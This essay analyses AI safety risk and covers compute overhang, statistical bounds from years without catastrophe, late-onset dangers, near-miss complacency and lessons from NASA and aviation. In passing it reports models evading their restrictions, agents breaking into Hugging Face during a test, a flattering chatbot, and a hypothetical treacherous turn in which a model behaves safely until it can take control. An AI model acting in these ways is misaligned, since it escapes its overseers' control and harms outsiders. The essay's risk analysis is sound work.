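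There are several good reasons to think that progress with a new method might be gradual. A weaker version would probably come first, and developers could combine it with language models to get results earlier. Evolution produced the brain through small changes that were mostly useful in themselves, so engineers might also benefit from reproducing some of the brain's parts before they had all of them. Computers took years to progress from the level of weak human players to that of the best in chess and Go.

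Byrnes agrees that early versions will be weak. He expects them to remain weaker than language models until the work is nearly finished, and doubts that adding parts of the new method to language models would help much. Iterative deployment depends on whether he is right, because people will deploy partial versions and learn from them only if those versions are useful before the work is finished.

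Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) considers how different a new kind of system would have to be from earlier ones. It treats the landmarks of AI as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason in writing in 2024. It argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning too. If so, some lessons about examining networks should still apply, but lessons about RLHF might not if developers train the new system another way.

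Three of the six landmarks on that list date from 2017 or later. If changes of that size continue at a similar rate, models will go through several more by 2045, even without a break as sharp as the one Byrnes expects.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It called insights from different training methods, as well as from earlier models, "useful but not definitive". In the same document, it described models that reason in writing as a new paradigm that it still had to learn to make safe through real use.

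A late arrival also makes a change of method more likely. If today's methods were enough, developers would probably reach transformative AI well before the 2040s at their current rate of investment. If it has not arrived by then, probably either those methods lacked something or a shortage or a government held developers back. Today's lessons are therefore less likely to apply in the cases where developers have the most time to learn.

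### Late but abrupt

In 2023, OpenAI preferred that AGI arrive early with a slow takeoff, partly because of an argument about computing power. In a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said that shorter timelines seemed easier to coordinate and more likely to bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

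A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could use for a more capable AI as soon as they knew how to build it. Suppose the missing piece is an idea, and the world's computing power doubles every two years. If researchers find the idea 14 years later than they might have, they have 128 times as much computing power available. They can train a larger system immediately, or run many more copies. If they had found it earlier, they would have had to wait for new chips and data centers, and would have seen weaker versions along the way.

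Readers of the passage disagreed about whether a long wait has this effect. One pointed out that a very early arrival could also leave a large overhang, because developers could still increase their spending a lot. Another distinguished ten years of continuous research from a ten-year halt followed by rapid development. Computing power grows in both cases, but researchers who keep working can use more of it as it becomes available.

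The reason for the delay therefore matters:

| Reason for the late arrival | What accumulates | Likely takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortage of chips or energy | Little unused computing power | More gradual |
| Many hard problems, solved one at a time | Little, because developers use each advance | More gradual |
| One missing idea | Computing power built for other kinds of AI | Possibly abrupt |
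| A ban on large training runs while chip production continues | Computing power that developers may not use for training | Possibly abrupt when the ban ends |

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops the case more fully, though neither of its two authors entirely accepts it. They agree that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be best, but argue that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely. Computing power grows in the meantime, and more companies might join the race, some of which might be less cautious. They also think time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly and governments can respond to dangers they can see.

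Whether a late arrival is better depends on how much more a year during takeoff is worth than an earlier year. Suppose a late arrival adds 14 years before takeoff but shortens takeoff from three years to six months. The loss of two and a half years outweighs the gain if a year during takeoff is worth more than 5.6 earlier years. One reader of the essay put the ratio for alignment research at about ten, which would favor an early arrival. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it probably differs between alignment research and, say, preparing hospitals for cyberattacks.

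The argument also assumes that developers can influence the speed of takeoff. Another reader replied that the speed depends mostly on the technology, and that companies have more control over when transformative AI arrives. If that is right, a company that hurries might lose years of preparation and still face an abrupt takeoff. Altman's conduct also raised doubts. He had given the stock of computing power as a reason for moving early, but he later sought funding to manufacture more AI chips, which would add to that stock.

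In a later statement, OpenAI called for "extreme caution" about a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence and said it would unilaterally hold off on further scaling if necessary. The statement also attributes AI progress mainly to growing computing power. The 2023 reasoning implies that holding back while other companies kept building data centers could increase the overhang. Holding back can still be right, since a company that has found a dangerous fault needs time to fix it, but it would be safer if chip production also slowed or developers spent some of the extra computing power on safety research.

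Even steady progress can make old safeguards useless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, objects in *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* that being predictable does not make a change safe. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects greater capability to make some safeguards fail at about the same time as it makes such failures much more dangerous. Small steps would help only if developers noticed in time that they were approaching that point.

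### What probably carries over

Lessons about handling incidents should last, because that work depends mainly on people. A company that knows who can stop a model, how to preserve the records and whom to warn can use that knowledge with a system of any design. But it will probably need to act faster. OpenAI withdrew a flattering chatbot within five days, which could be far too slow for agents that can break into another company's systems.

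Access controls also carry over in part, because it is sensible to give a model only the permissions it needs, whatever its aims are. Specific barriers may stop working on later models, since OpenAI's long-running model had already found a way around one. Each new model therefore needs new attempts to break its restrictions, ideally by people who did not build those restrictions.

Monitoring practices will probably stay useful for longer than specific monitoring tools. Judging a whole sequence of actions, as OpenAI learned to do, will still make sense for a much stronger system. But a monitor that relies on reading the system's reasoning will be much less useful if that reasoning is in a form people cannot read.

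Evidence about a model's motives is the least likely to carry over to later systems. Good behavior from a weak system may come from good aims, from a lack of opportunity, or from aims that will lead to different behavior once the system has more options. *Putting up Bumpers* similarly predicts that both the training methods and the audits will become less reliable for systems much better than people at reasoning. Safeguards that would hold even if the model were hostile depend less on judging its motives, so working on them is a better use of early releases than collecting examples of good behavior.

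Extra years would also let developers measure how well lessons carry over to new models. Before each release, they could write down which safeguards they expect to keep working, then test them on the new model and publish the failures. Over dozens of releases, this would show how quickly different kinds of lessons go out of date. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. A sudden rise in failed predictions would be a good reason to stop. A long run of correct predictions would justify more confidence in the safeguards, but not much more about what a model would do if it could take over.

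## What years without a catastrophe prove

If transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, people may by then have lived through 20 years without an AI catastrophe. They would have good reason to worry somewhat less than before. Statistics gives a rough idea of how much less they could worry before becoming complacent.

### The zero-failure bound

Assume that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, and that the years are independent, so that what happens in one tells nobody anything about the next. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95 percent confidence, one finds the value of p at which a record this good would occur only 5 percent of the time:

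(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed. With n = 20, the formula gives 13.9 percent, so 20 years without a catastrophe rule out only constant yearly rates above about 14 percent.

| Quiet years | Highest yearly rate not ruled out |
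| --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Rates well below 14 percent could still be alarming. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 5 percent, the world would have a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 years without one.

For longer records, the bound is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had had no disasters with a new procedure and were tempted to report a risk of zero.

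Counting in smaller units does not improve the result. Twenty years contain about 7,300 days, so the rule of three puts the daily rate below about 0.04 percent, which again adds up to 15 percent over a year. The same is true of counting conversations or attempted attacks, if their number stays the same each year.

A bound of 14 percent is not an estimate of the rate, and it does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 14 percent, although people often read it that way. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the confidence level of a bound and the probability that the rate is below it are kinds of "confidence" with radically different meanings. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a set of beliefs about the rate from before the record began.

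When the record contains no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) starts with a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After 20 trials without a failure, this prior gives a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 13.3 percent. Other priors that are supposed to be neutral put that limit much closer to zero. The first prior is hardly neutral either, since it implies a 50 percent chance that catastrophes happen in more than half of all years.

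Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever is already known. In their example, 167 patients receive a new dye for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the reaction rate. But doctors know that the old dye caused serious reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and a prior based on this lowers the limit to 0.11 percent. Somebody who thinks the yearly risk from AI is far below 14 percent may be right, but most of the support for that belief has to come from evidence other than the years without a catastrophe. No older technology is similar enough to AI to provide a prior as the old dye did.

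### When the system changes

The bound assumes that the observed system stays the same, but developers replace their AI models every few months. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this rule is too strict, because a small change usually makes old evidence less relevant but not worthless.

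*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much less relevant a clean record becomes when conditions change in one case. A self-driving car has a clean record from autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be in the same city in spring and summer. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, so a much longer winter record would add little.

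That example involved the same car in conditions that were probably easier. A new AI model differs from the old one, and people give it harder work. A developer can often show that the new model is no worse on ordinary errors. But whether a more capable model is more likely to try to take control is disputed, so the developer cannot assume that it isn't and rely on the old model's record.

The years may not be independent. Successive models might all behave well for a shared reason, such as having no opportunity to do serious harm, in which case 20 years of good behavior would be closer to one observation than to 20. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor who allows for this correlation can even lose confidence as failure-free tests accumulate, because a very long run without failures is what one would expect if each result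 mostly repeated the one before. The exception is a system so simple that it may contain no faults, such as a nuclear reactor's protection system, but a large neural network is too complex to qualify.

### Why experience cannot establish very low rates

For the worst risks, society would want a failure rate far below 1 percent a year. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why nobody can establish such rates by watching a system run. Its main example is the rule that critical equipment in airliners should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours.

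Suppose that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that the observer has no other information about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the chance of it running for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Without strong prior beliefs, an observer who has seen a program run without failure should give it an even chance of running as long again. To give it an even chance of running a billion more hours, the observer would need to have already seen it run for a billion, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the wait, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on those beliefs. An observer who runs a program for a thousand hours and concludes that it will probably last a million must have more or less believed that at the start.

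By this formula, 20 quiet years give a 95 percent chance of one more and a 50 percent chance of 20 more. Those chances are too high if the danger depends on how much people use AI and use is growing fast. If use doubles every year, next year's use will slightly exceed all the use so far. The chance that next year is quiet is then about 50 percent, whether the record is five years long or 20. People know more about AI than the formula assumes, but the example shows how counting calendar years can overstate experience.

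Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. By the 40th failure in one military command system, testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated average time to failure at that point. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times the then-current estimate. Data from some large systems showed that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider something close to iterative deployment, in which engineers make a series of small improvements and leave each in use long enough to build up a convincing record. They think this can work for simple machines, but in complex software a repair may introduce a new fault, and in some large systems repairs eventually became as likely to do harm as good. They still recommend small steps, along with simple connections between parts and safety monitors as independent as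 possible of the main system.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still held the same basic view. Cheap computing had made far more simulated testing possible, but this had only replaced the earlier doubt with doubt about whether the simulation and its scoring could be trusted. Some readers thought they had proposed a fixed numerical limit, but they said they never had, since the limit depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

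### What experience does establish

Later work has found a more modest use for a clean record. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts from a well-known calculation about self-driving cars. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars are as safe as the average American driver. If it were already 90 percent confident that its cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver, it would still need 69 million miles.

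They suggest asking instead whether the fleet will probably get through a limited next period without an accident. The company starts with a small fleet, uses its clean record to justify a somewhat larger one, and controls the growth so that the risk stays within an agreed limit. This is a sound argument for staged access, but it requires someone to accept a small chance of an accident at each stage. That is easier when the accident is a car crash than when it is the loss of control over AI.

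Operation without accidents is especially good evidence against large, frequent failures. In slides for a workshop, Strigini (2025) imagines an assessor who is 90 percent sure of an argument that puts the risk at one in ten million per mission. If the argument is wrong, the risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong. After 500 missions without an accident, that chance falls to less than 0.1 percent and the overall risk to about seven in a million. A developer that starts with a good safety argument can therefore become much more confident after a fairly short record, provided that the danger, if real, would have been present during that period.

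### How quiet years should change adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a risky technology if people worry less with each year that passes without a disaster. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. A disaster may or may not happen. If it does, the new technology starts doing damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

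Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike if so. While nothing happens, the belief falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If the belief starts at μ₀, then after t quiet years it is

μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability that a disaster is coming (μ₀) at 20 percent and its arrival rate (λ) at 0.05 per year, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to 8.4 percent, and after 40 years it falls to 3.3 percent.

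A sector should switch when its extra output outweighs the expected damage from being stuck with a harmful technology. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should go first, and the others should wait while the belief falls. Adoption is therefore gradual, and it tends to speed up because halving the belief roughly doubles the damage worth risking. In the version they published in 2024, Acemoglu and Lensman call the best path "gradual and typically convex", meaning that adoption typically accelerates. But if sectors differ mainly in how much they gain from the technology, and not in how much damage it could do, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

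Faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. In the model a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the possible damage grows faster too. And when a technology is growing quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay costs little by comparison. Putting the paper's numbers into its formula gives the following dates:

| Yearly growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
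| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The faster technology is worth trying sooner in the safest sectors and much later in the most dangerous ones. Private companies would adopt it too soon in every sector where they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on that outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without a catastrophe.

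The dates deserve little weight, because Acemoglu and Lensman say that the right values are very uncertain. Unlike Gans, they also assume that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. More important for a late arrival, they assume that the disaster, if there is one, could happen from the first day. Every quiet year is then a year in which it could have happened but didn't.

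### A danger that starts late

Some dangers from AI may not exist yet. For example, a model that cannot disable its monitors poses no risk of doing so, however long it runs. The following calculation uses illustrative numbers to show how much this matters.

Begin with a 20 percent probability that AI is dangerous and a yearly hazard of 0.1, present from the start. The chance that such a danger stays quiet for 20 years is e⁻², or about 0.135. By the formula above, the belief falls to

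0.2 × 0.135 / (0.2 × 0.135 + 0.8) = 3.3 percent.

The same 20 percent could instead be split equally between two dangers. One is the danger that is present from the start. The other begins only when AI passes some threshold of capability, which it does not reach during the 20 years. If this second danger exists, those years are certain to pass without a catastrophe, just as they are if AI is safe.

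| Possibility | Probability at the start | Chance of 20 quiet years | Product | Probability afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is safe | 80% | 1 | 0.800 | 87.6% |
| Danger from the start | 10% | 0.135 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Danger above the threshold | 10% | 1 | 0.100 | 10.9% |

The total probability of danger falls only to 12.4 percent, and nearly all of that is danger of the late kind. The probability of late danger has risen slightly, because the quiet years have made one of the alternatives less likely. More quiet years below the threshold would barely lower the total, which they can never bring below 11.1 percent.

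The result depends on how much of the prior is assigned to the late danger. After 20 years, the belief falls to 8 percent if that share is a quarter and to 16 percent if it is three-quarters. If the whole prior is assigned to the late danger, the belief stays at 20 percent.

In the equal case, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is about 0.14 percent while AI stays below the threshold. It rises to about 1.2 percent in the first year above it, and nothing in the record would have shown the increase coming. A government that treated all danger as the early kind would by then put the probability of danger at about 3 percent. Following Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, it would have let adoption accelerate, so many sectors would already depend on the technology when the late danger arrived.

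Anyone can imagine a late danger for any technology, and no number of years without a catastrophe could refute it, so the 10 percent needs support of its own. AI has some such support. A treacherous turn, in which a model cooperates only until it is strong enough to win, would begin above a capability threshold for reasons that people can examine. The same is true of help with a weapon that no current model can design. A late danger without such a reason should get a much smaller share. People can also learn about a late danger without waiting, for example by testing how close models are to the abilities it would require.

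A long record is therefore most informative about dangers that already exist and have many chances to occur. Fraud, routine cyberattacks and software errors happen all the time, so developers can count them and see whether the rate is falling. The absence of a very large fraud would also be informative if criminals had been trying throughout, though it would support only the modest bounds above. The record provides much less evidence about attacks that need skills no released model has had, and almost none about a takeover by systems that were never able to attempt one. It also provides little evidence about harms that take decades to appear, because 20 years may not be long enough to see them.

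### Near misses and measured precursors

All these calculations treat a year as either catastrophic or quiet and ignore most of what happened in it. Researchers studying self-driving cars have faced the same problem. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that counting miles is impractical for rare catastrophes, and describes methods that combine tests, data from the road and near misses. Aviation authorities have required airlines to report and analyze severe incidents for decades. Bishop and colleagues point out that accident rates have fallen continuously over that time, though other improvements presumably helped.

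When a catastrophe has to pass through several stages, precursors can support much stronger claims than years without a catastrophe. Suppose AI agents break out of their test environments ten times a year. In a tenth of these cases they also evade the developer's monitors, and in a tenth of those they reach a system where they could do catastrophic damage. A last safeguard there has worked in all 300 separate trials, so the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than 1 percent. Multiplying these figures gives at most one catastrophe by this route in about 1,000 years, or 0.1 percent a year. Twenty years without a catastrophe could, on their own, only rule out rates above 14 percent a year.

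The multiplication is valid only if the last safeguard works as well against agents that have already beaten the others. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for another. Similarly, an agent clever enough to evade the monitors may be unusually good at beating the last safeguard. If such agents beat it half the time, the yearly rate would be 5 percent. Developers would need to test the safeguard against their most capable models, since tests against average ones could mislead them badly.

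Bishop and colleagues think the main difficulty with near misses is working out how they relate to accidents. That is harder for AI than for cars, where engineers can compare sudden braking with later crashes. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that such attacks can happen, but not how often they happen relative to anything worse. Psychologists have also found that people can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss and treat a lucky escape as proof that the system is safe.

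Finding no precursors could reduce the belief in a late danger, which years without a catastrophe cannot do. Suppose the late danger in the earlier example had a 50 percent chance of producing a detectable sign before AI reached the threshold, perhaps a clumsy attempt to disable a monitor. If 20 years of careful monitoring found no such sign, the total probability of danger would fall to 7.4 percent instead of 12.4 percent. If the chance of a sign were 10 percent, the total would fall to 11.5 percent. Monitoring is therefore much more informative about dangers that develop gradually than about a model that deliberately behaves safely until the threshold, and a developer that did not look for precursors could not count their absence as evidence.

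## How quiet years breed complacency

In the earlier example of a danger that starts late, 20 quiet years justified lowering the probability of danger only from 20 percent to about 12. People who lowered it to 3 percent would be complacent, and so would people who still said 12 percent but had stopped acting on it. Psychologists have found both habits in experiments, and NASA's history suggests that organizations can acquire them too.

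### Rare losses and small samples

Using a safeguard means accepting a sure loss to avoid a rare but larger one. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave students at the Technion in Israel a simple version of this choice. They could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average.

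Some of the students read these odds on a screen. Others saw two buttons, one for each option. Each press produced a random outcome from that option, and they could press as often as they liked before choosing for real money. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons.

The experiment had 100 students and six problems, some about gains and some about losses. The two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. In all six problems, the difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, and it was statistically significant in five. Each percentage comes from only 25 students, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

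Most of the students who used the buttons made too few draws. The median student made about 15, split between the two buttons. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10 percent chance of a large loss has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss. In the problem above, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than the odds implied chose the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

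Later studies found a smaller effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data from more than 6,000 participants and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, and it nearly vanished when both options were risky. When one option was safe, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer. Decisions about safeguards are usually choices between a safe option and a risky one, so the 20-point figure is more relevant here. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference to the gap.

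It is debatable whether any of this is a mistake. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an objection by the psychologists Fox and Hadar, who attribute the gap to sampling error. A student who has never seen the large loss has no reason to fear it. The paper argues that people underweight rare events even without sampling error. The combined data partly support both sides. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, and in 36 percent of choices people had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes. But a gap remained when researchers almost eliminated sampling error.

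This matters for AI because people have heard many warnings about it. They are more like people who know the odds and then watch what happens than like the students with unlabeled buttons. In experiments where people knew the odds, they chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to accept the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback, they preferred the gamble. The chance of five rounds without the large loss is 77 percent, so most people had seen nothing surprising. Since they already knew the odds, a few rounds without the large loss should not have changed their minds.

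Wulff and colleagues also found that recent draws had extra influence only when people chose when to stop drawing, which suggests that they tended to stop after a persuasive run. A developer that stages access could fool itself in the same way if it ends a trial as soon as the latest results look good.

Each student in these experiments also saw a separate sample, so when one missed the rare loss, another had usually seen it. They could have learned more by sharing what they saw. Hospitals and countries can share information about local harms from AI in the same way, but sharing doesn't help with a global catastrophe, because everyone has lived through the same quiet years.

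### Near misses that look like successes

Quiet years usually contain some narrow escapes, which ought to keep people alert. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, which excludes disasters that somebody averted by a last-minute heroic effort.

People often give themselves credit for such luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not.

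Those people felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. This is hard to defend as learning. If somebody gives the same probability as before but takes more risk, the lucky escape has changed their decision without any argument linking the two. Somebody who instead concludes that the system is sturdier than it looked may be wrong, but others can at least check that conclusion.

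Experts also become complacent after near misses. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes experiments on floods and hurricanes that included both members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance, with some buying none, and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

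A purely random task shows the effect of luck most clearly. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* describes experiments in which people predicted five coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. The safest bet paid 25 cents whatever happened, and the riskiest paid $8 for five correct predictions. The bet with the highest average payout was on at least three correct, which paid $2 and had an even chance of winning. Earlier tosses could not change that, yet in three experiments, people who had done well in the first round made riskier bets in the second. Another experiment, with a cruder measure of risk-taking, did not find the effect.

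Near misses can also make people more careful. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as disasters they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as disasters that almost happened. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about earlier hurricanes. Those who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than those who heard nothing, but those who heard about a near miss with conspicuous damage did not. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but did not change their general willingness to take risks.

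OpenAI had a near miss of this kind when its long-running model posted results in public and the post happened to be harmless. The company treated the incident as a warning, at least while the fault was fresh and the model was still in use. But anyone describing such an incident later can truthfully say that it did no evident harm, and a company has an obvious interest in describing it that way. The experiments suggest that people who heard this description would be less careful than if they had never heard of the incident.

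### NASA before the loss of Columbia

Organizations can make these mistakes over decades, while the people in them change. During the Apollo program, NASA's risk analysts predicted that many astronauts would die. Managers feared that such forecasts would damage the program, and NASA stopped producing them. The forecasts did not come true, probably because the engineers had worked obsessively to reduce the risks. But after the moon landings succeeded, the forecasts looked far too gloomy. On one reading of this history, NASA concluded from its success that good engineering could overcome almost any risk, and it accepted more risk when it designed the space shuttle.

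A safeguard can lose support by working well, because people see less of the danger it prevents and can more easily argue that they never needed it.

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, and those crews had come home. Seven harmless strikes are very weak evidence of safety, because by the zero-failure bound they rule out only a chance of disaster above about 35 percent per strike.

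Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision to launch the shuttle Challenger in 1986, called this kind of habit the "normalization of deviance". People see something that should not happen, nothing bad follows, and they come to treat it as normal. Each decision looks reasonable beside the last one, so the risk can grow large without anyone having to decide to take it or defend it.

The investigators of the Columbia accident took a similar view, tracing its organizational causes to the shuttle program's "history and culture" and to practices that had developed over many years (NASA, 2006). The same volume quotes the scholar La Porte, who calls organizational culture a "slippery concept". I think he is right, because investigators can almost always find bad habits after a disaster, and they rarely look as hard at organizations that had the same habits and were luckier. The NASA cases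 therefore show how complacency can lead to a disaster, but not how often it does.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University compared different periods at NASA and found that the agency recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The space shuttle Columbia flew in a period when NASA recorded few near misses. A low count can therefore mean that people are paying less attention. Suppose that near misses fall from 100 a year to 80, while the share that staff report falls from a half to a quarter. Reports would drop from 50 to 20, and managers would see a 60 percent improvement when the real one was 20 percent. An AI company could misread a fall in reported incidents in the same way.

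### False alarms

People can also stop heeding warnings, because even a good warning system for a rare danger will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a danger is present in 1 percent of years, and a system gives a warning in 90 percent of those years and in 5 percent of the safe ones. About 85 percent of its warnings would be false. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 18 percent over a four-year wait for transformative AI and 60 percent over an 18-year wait.

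People may stop listening to warnings after quiet years. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace-safety professionals, says that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study of aftershock warnings after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had suffered little damage in the earthquake tended to think that later shocks would spare them too.

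But the best-known test of the idea with hurricanes, research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that Dillon summarizes, found no "cry wolf" effect. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions.

So a false alarm does not have to weaken the next warning. But Bertha may have eroded trust less than most false alarms would, because it did hit a neighboring state. South Carolinians could see that the forecasters had been right about the storm and wrong only about its path. Warnings about AI catastrophe lack that kind of evidence. When little visible harm followed the release of GPT-2, nobody could point to harm elsewhere to show that the warnings had been partly right. Miles Brundage's worry about how people remember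 that episode is, in effect, a worry about false-alarm fatigue.

### Why airlines have stayed careful

Accident rates in commercial aviation have fallen for decades while airlines have kept looking for faults, so long success does not always end in carelessness. This is surprising because success usually leads managers to settle into routines and search less for improvements, according to Georgetown University's account of research on airlines by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley. Airlines have resisted that tendency at least partly because they study near misses as well as crashes.

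A steady supply of small failures probably helps airlines, because it can show that safety is getting worse before anyone dies. Suppose that poor maintenance doubles the rate of every kind of failure. Managers will probably notice within a year if small failures rise from 10 a year to 20, but they may work a whole career without noticing that disasters have risen from one every 50 years to one every 25.

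Investigators from outside the airline usually examine serious accidents, so the people who made a decision do not judge it themselves. Pilots also fly in the aircraft they operate, so an accident can harm the people best placed to prevent it.

The shuttle program had less of all three features than aviation does. It flew rarely, so it had fewer small failures to learn from. Between disasters, NASA's own managers judged the foam strikes. The managers who approved launches also didn't share the astronauts' physical risk. The comparison fits the three features well, but we can't tell from it which matters most, because aviation has all three. Shuttles were also inherently more dangerous than airliners.

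Some researchers doubt that vigilance is enough. In Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", the parts of some systems interact in such complex ways that a serious failure will eventually happen whatever the operators do. Researchers who study "high-reliability organizations", which run hazardous operations with very few accidents, think training and constant attention can prevent many of these failures.

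NASA's record contains some evidence for each side. Space Insider's *Navigating Organizational Pressures Could Reduce Future Spaceflight Accidents, Study Suggests* reports a review that applied Perrow's theory to NASA's four major accidents in human spaceflight. The review counted only Apollo 13, where an oxygen tank exploded, as a normal accident. If it is right, better decisions could have prevented the Apollo 1 fire and the losses of Challenger and Columbia. Apollo 13 was also the only one of the four whose crew survived, so even an unavoidable failure need not become a disaster. Four accidents are too few to settle the dispute, and it is easier to call an accident avoidable once its cause is known.

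Neither Perrow's view nor his opponents' supports cutting safeguards just because nothing has gone wrong. If his opponents are right, careful companies could run dangerous systems safely for a long time, but only while they kept up the effort. If Perrow is right about advanced AI, quiet years would be due more to luck than to skill, and developers would have even less reason to relax.

### Which of these conditions AI has

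AI deployment resembles aviation for some risks and the shuttle program for others:

| Condition | Everyday errors and misuse | Loss of control over AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent small failures | Yes, many every day | Some, mostly in tests and internal use |
| Independent investigation | Partial | Partial, and dependent on what companies disclose |
| Those who run the system bear the loss | Partly, through lost customers | Partly, but most of the loss falls on outsiders |

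Chatbots often make mistakes, and users complain. When GPT-4o became too flattering, public complaints reached OpenAI within days. Complacency about such errors should fade fairly soon, but it could last much longer for delayed and diffuse harms.

There have also been warnings about loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and its long-running model found ways around its restrictions. These warnings are more like the space shuttle's foam strikes than an airline's daily stream of small faults, because there are few of them and the company that built the system is usually the first to interpret them.

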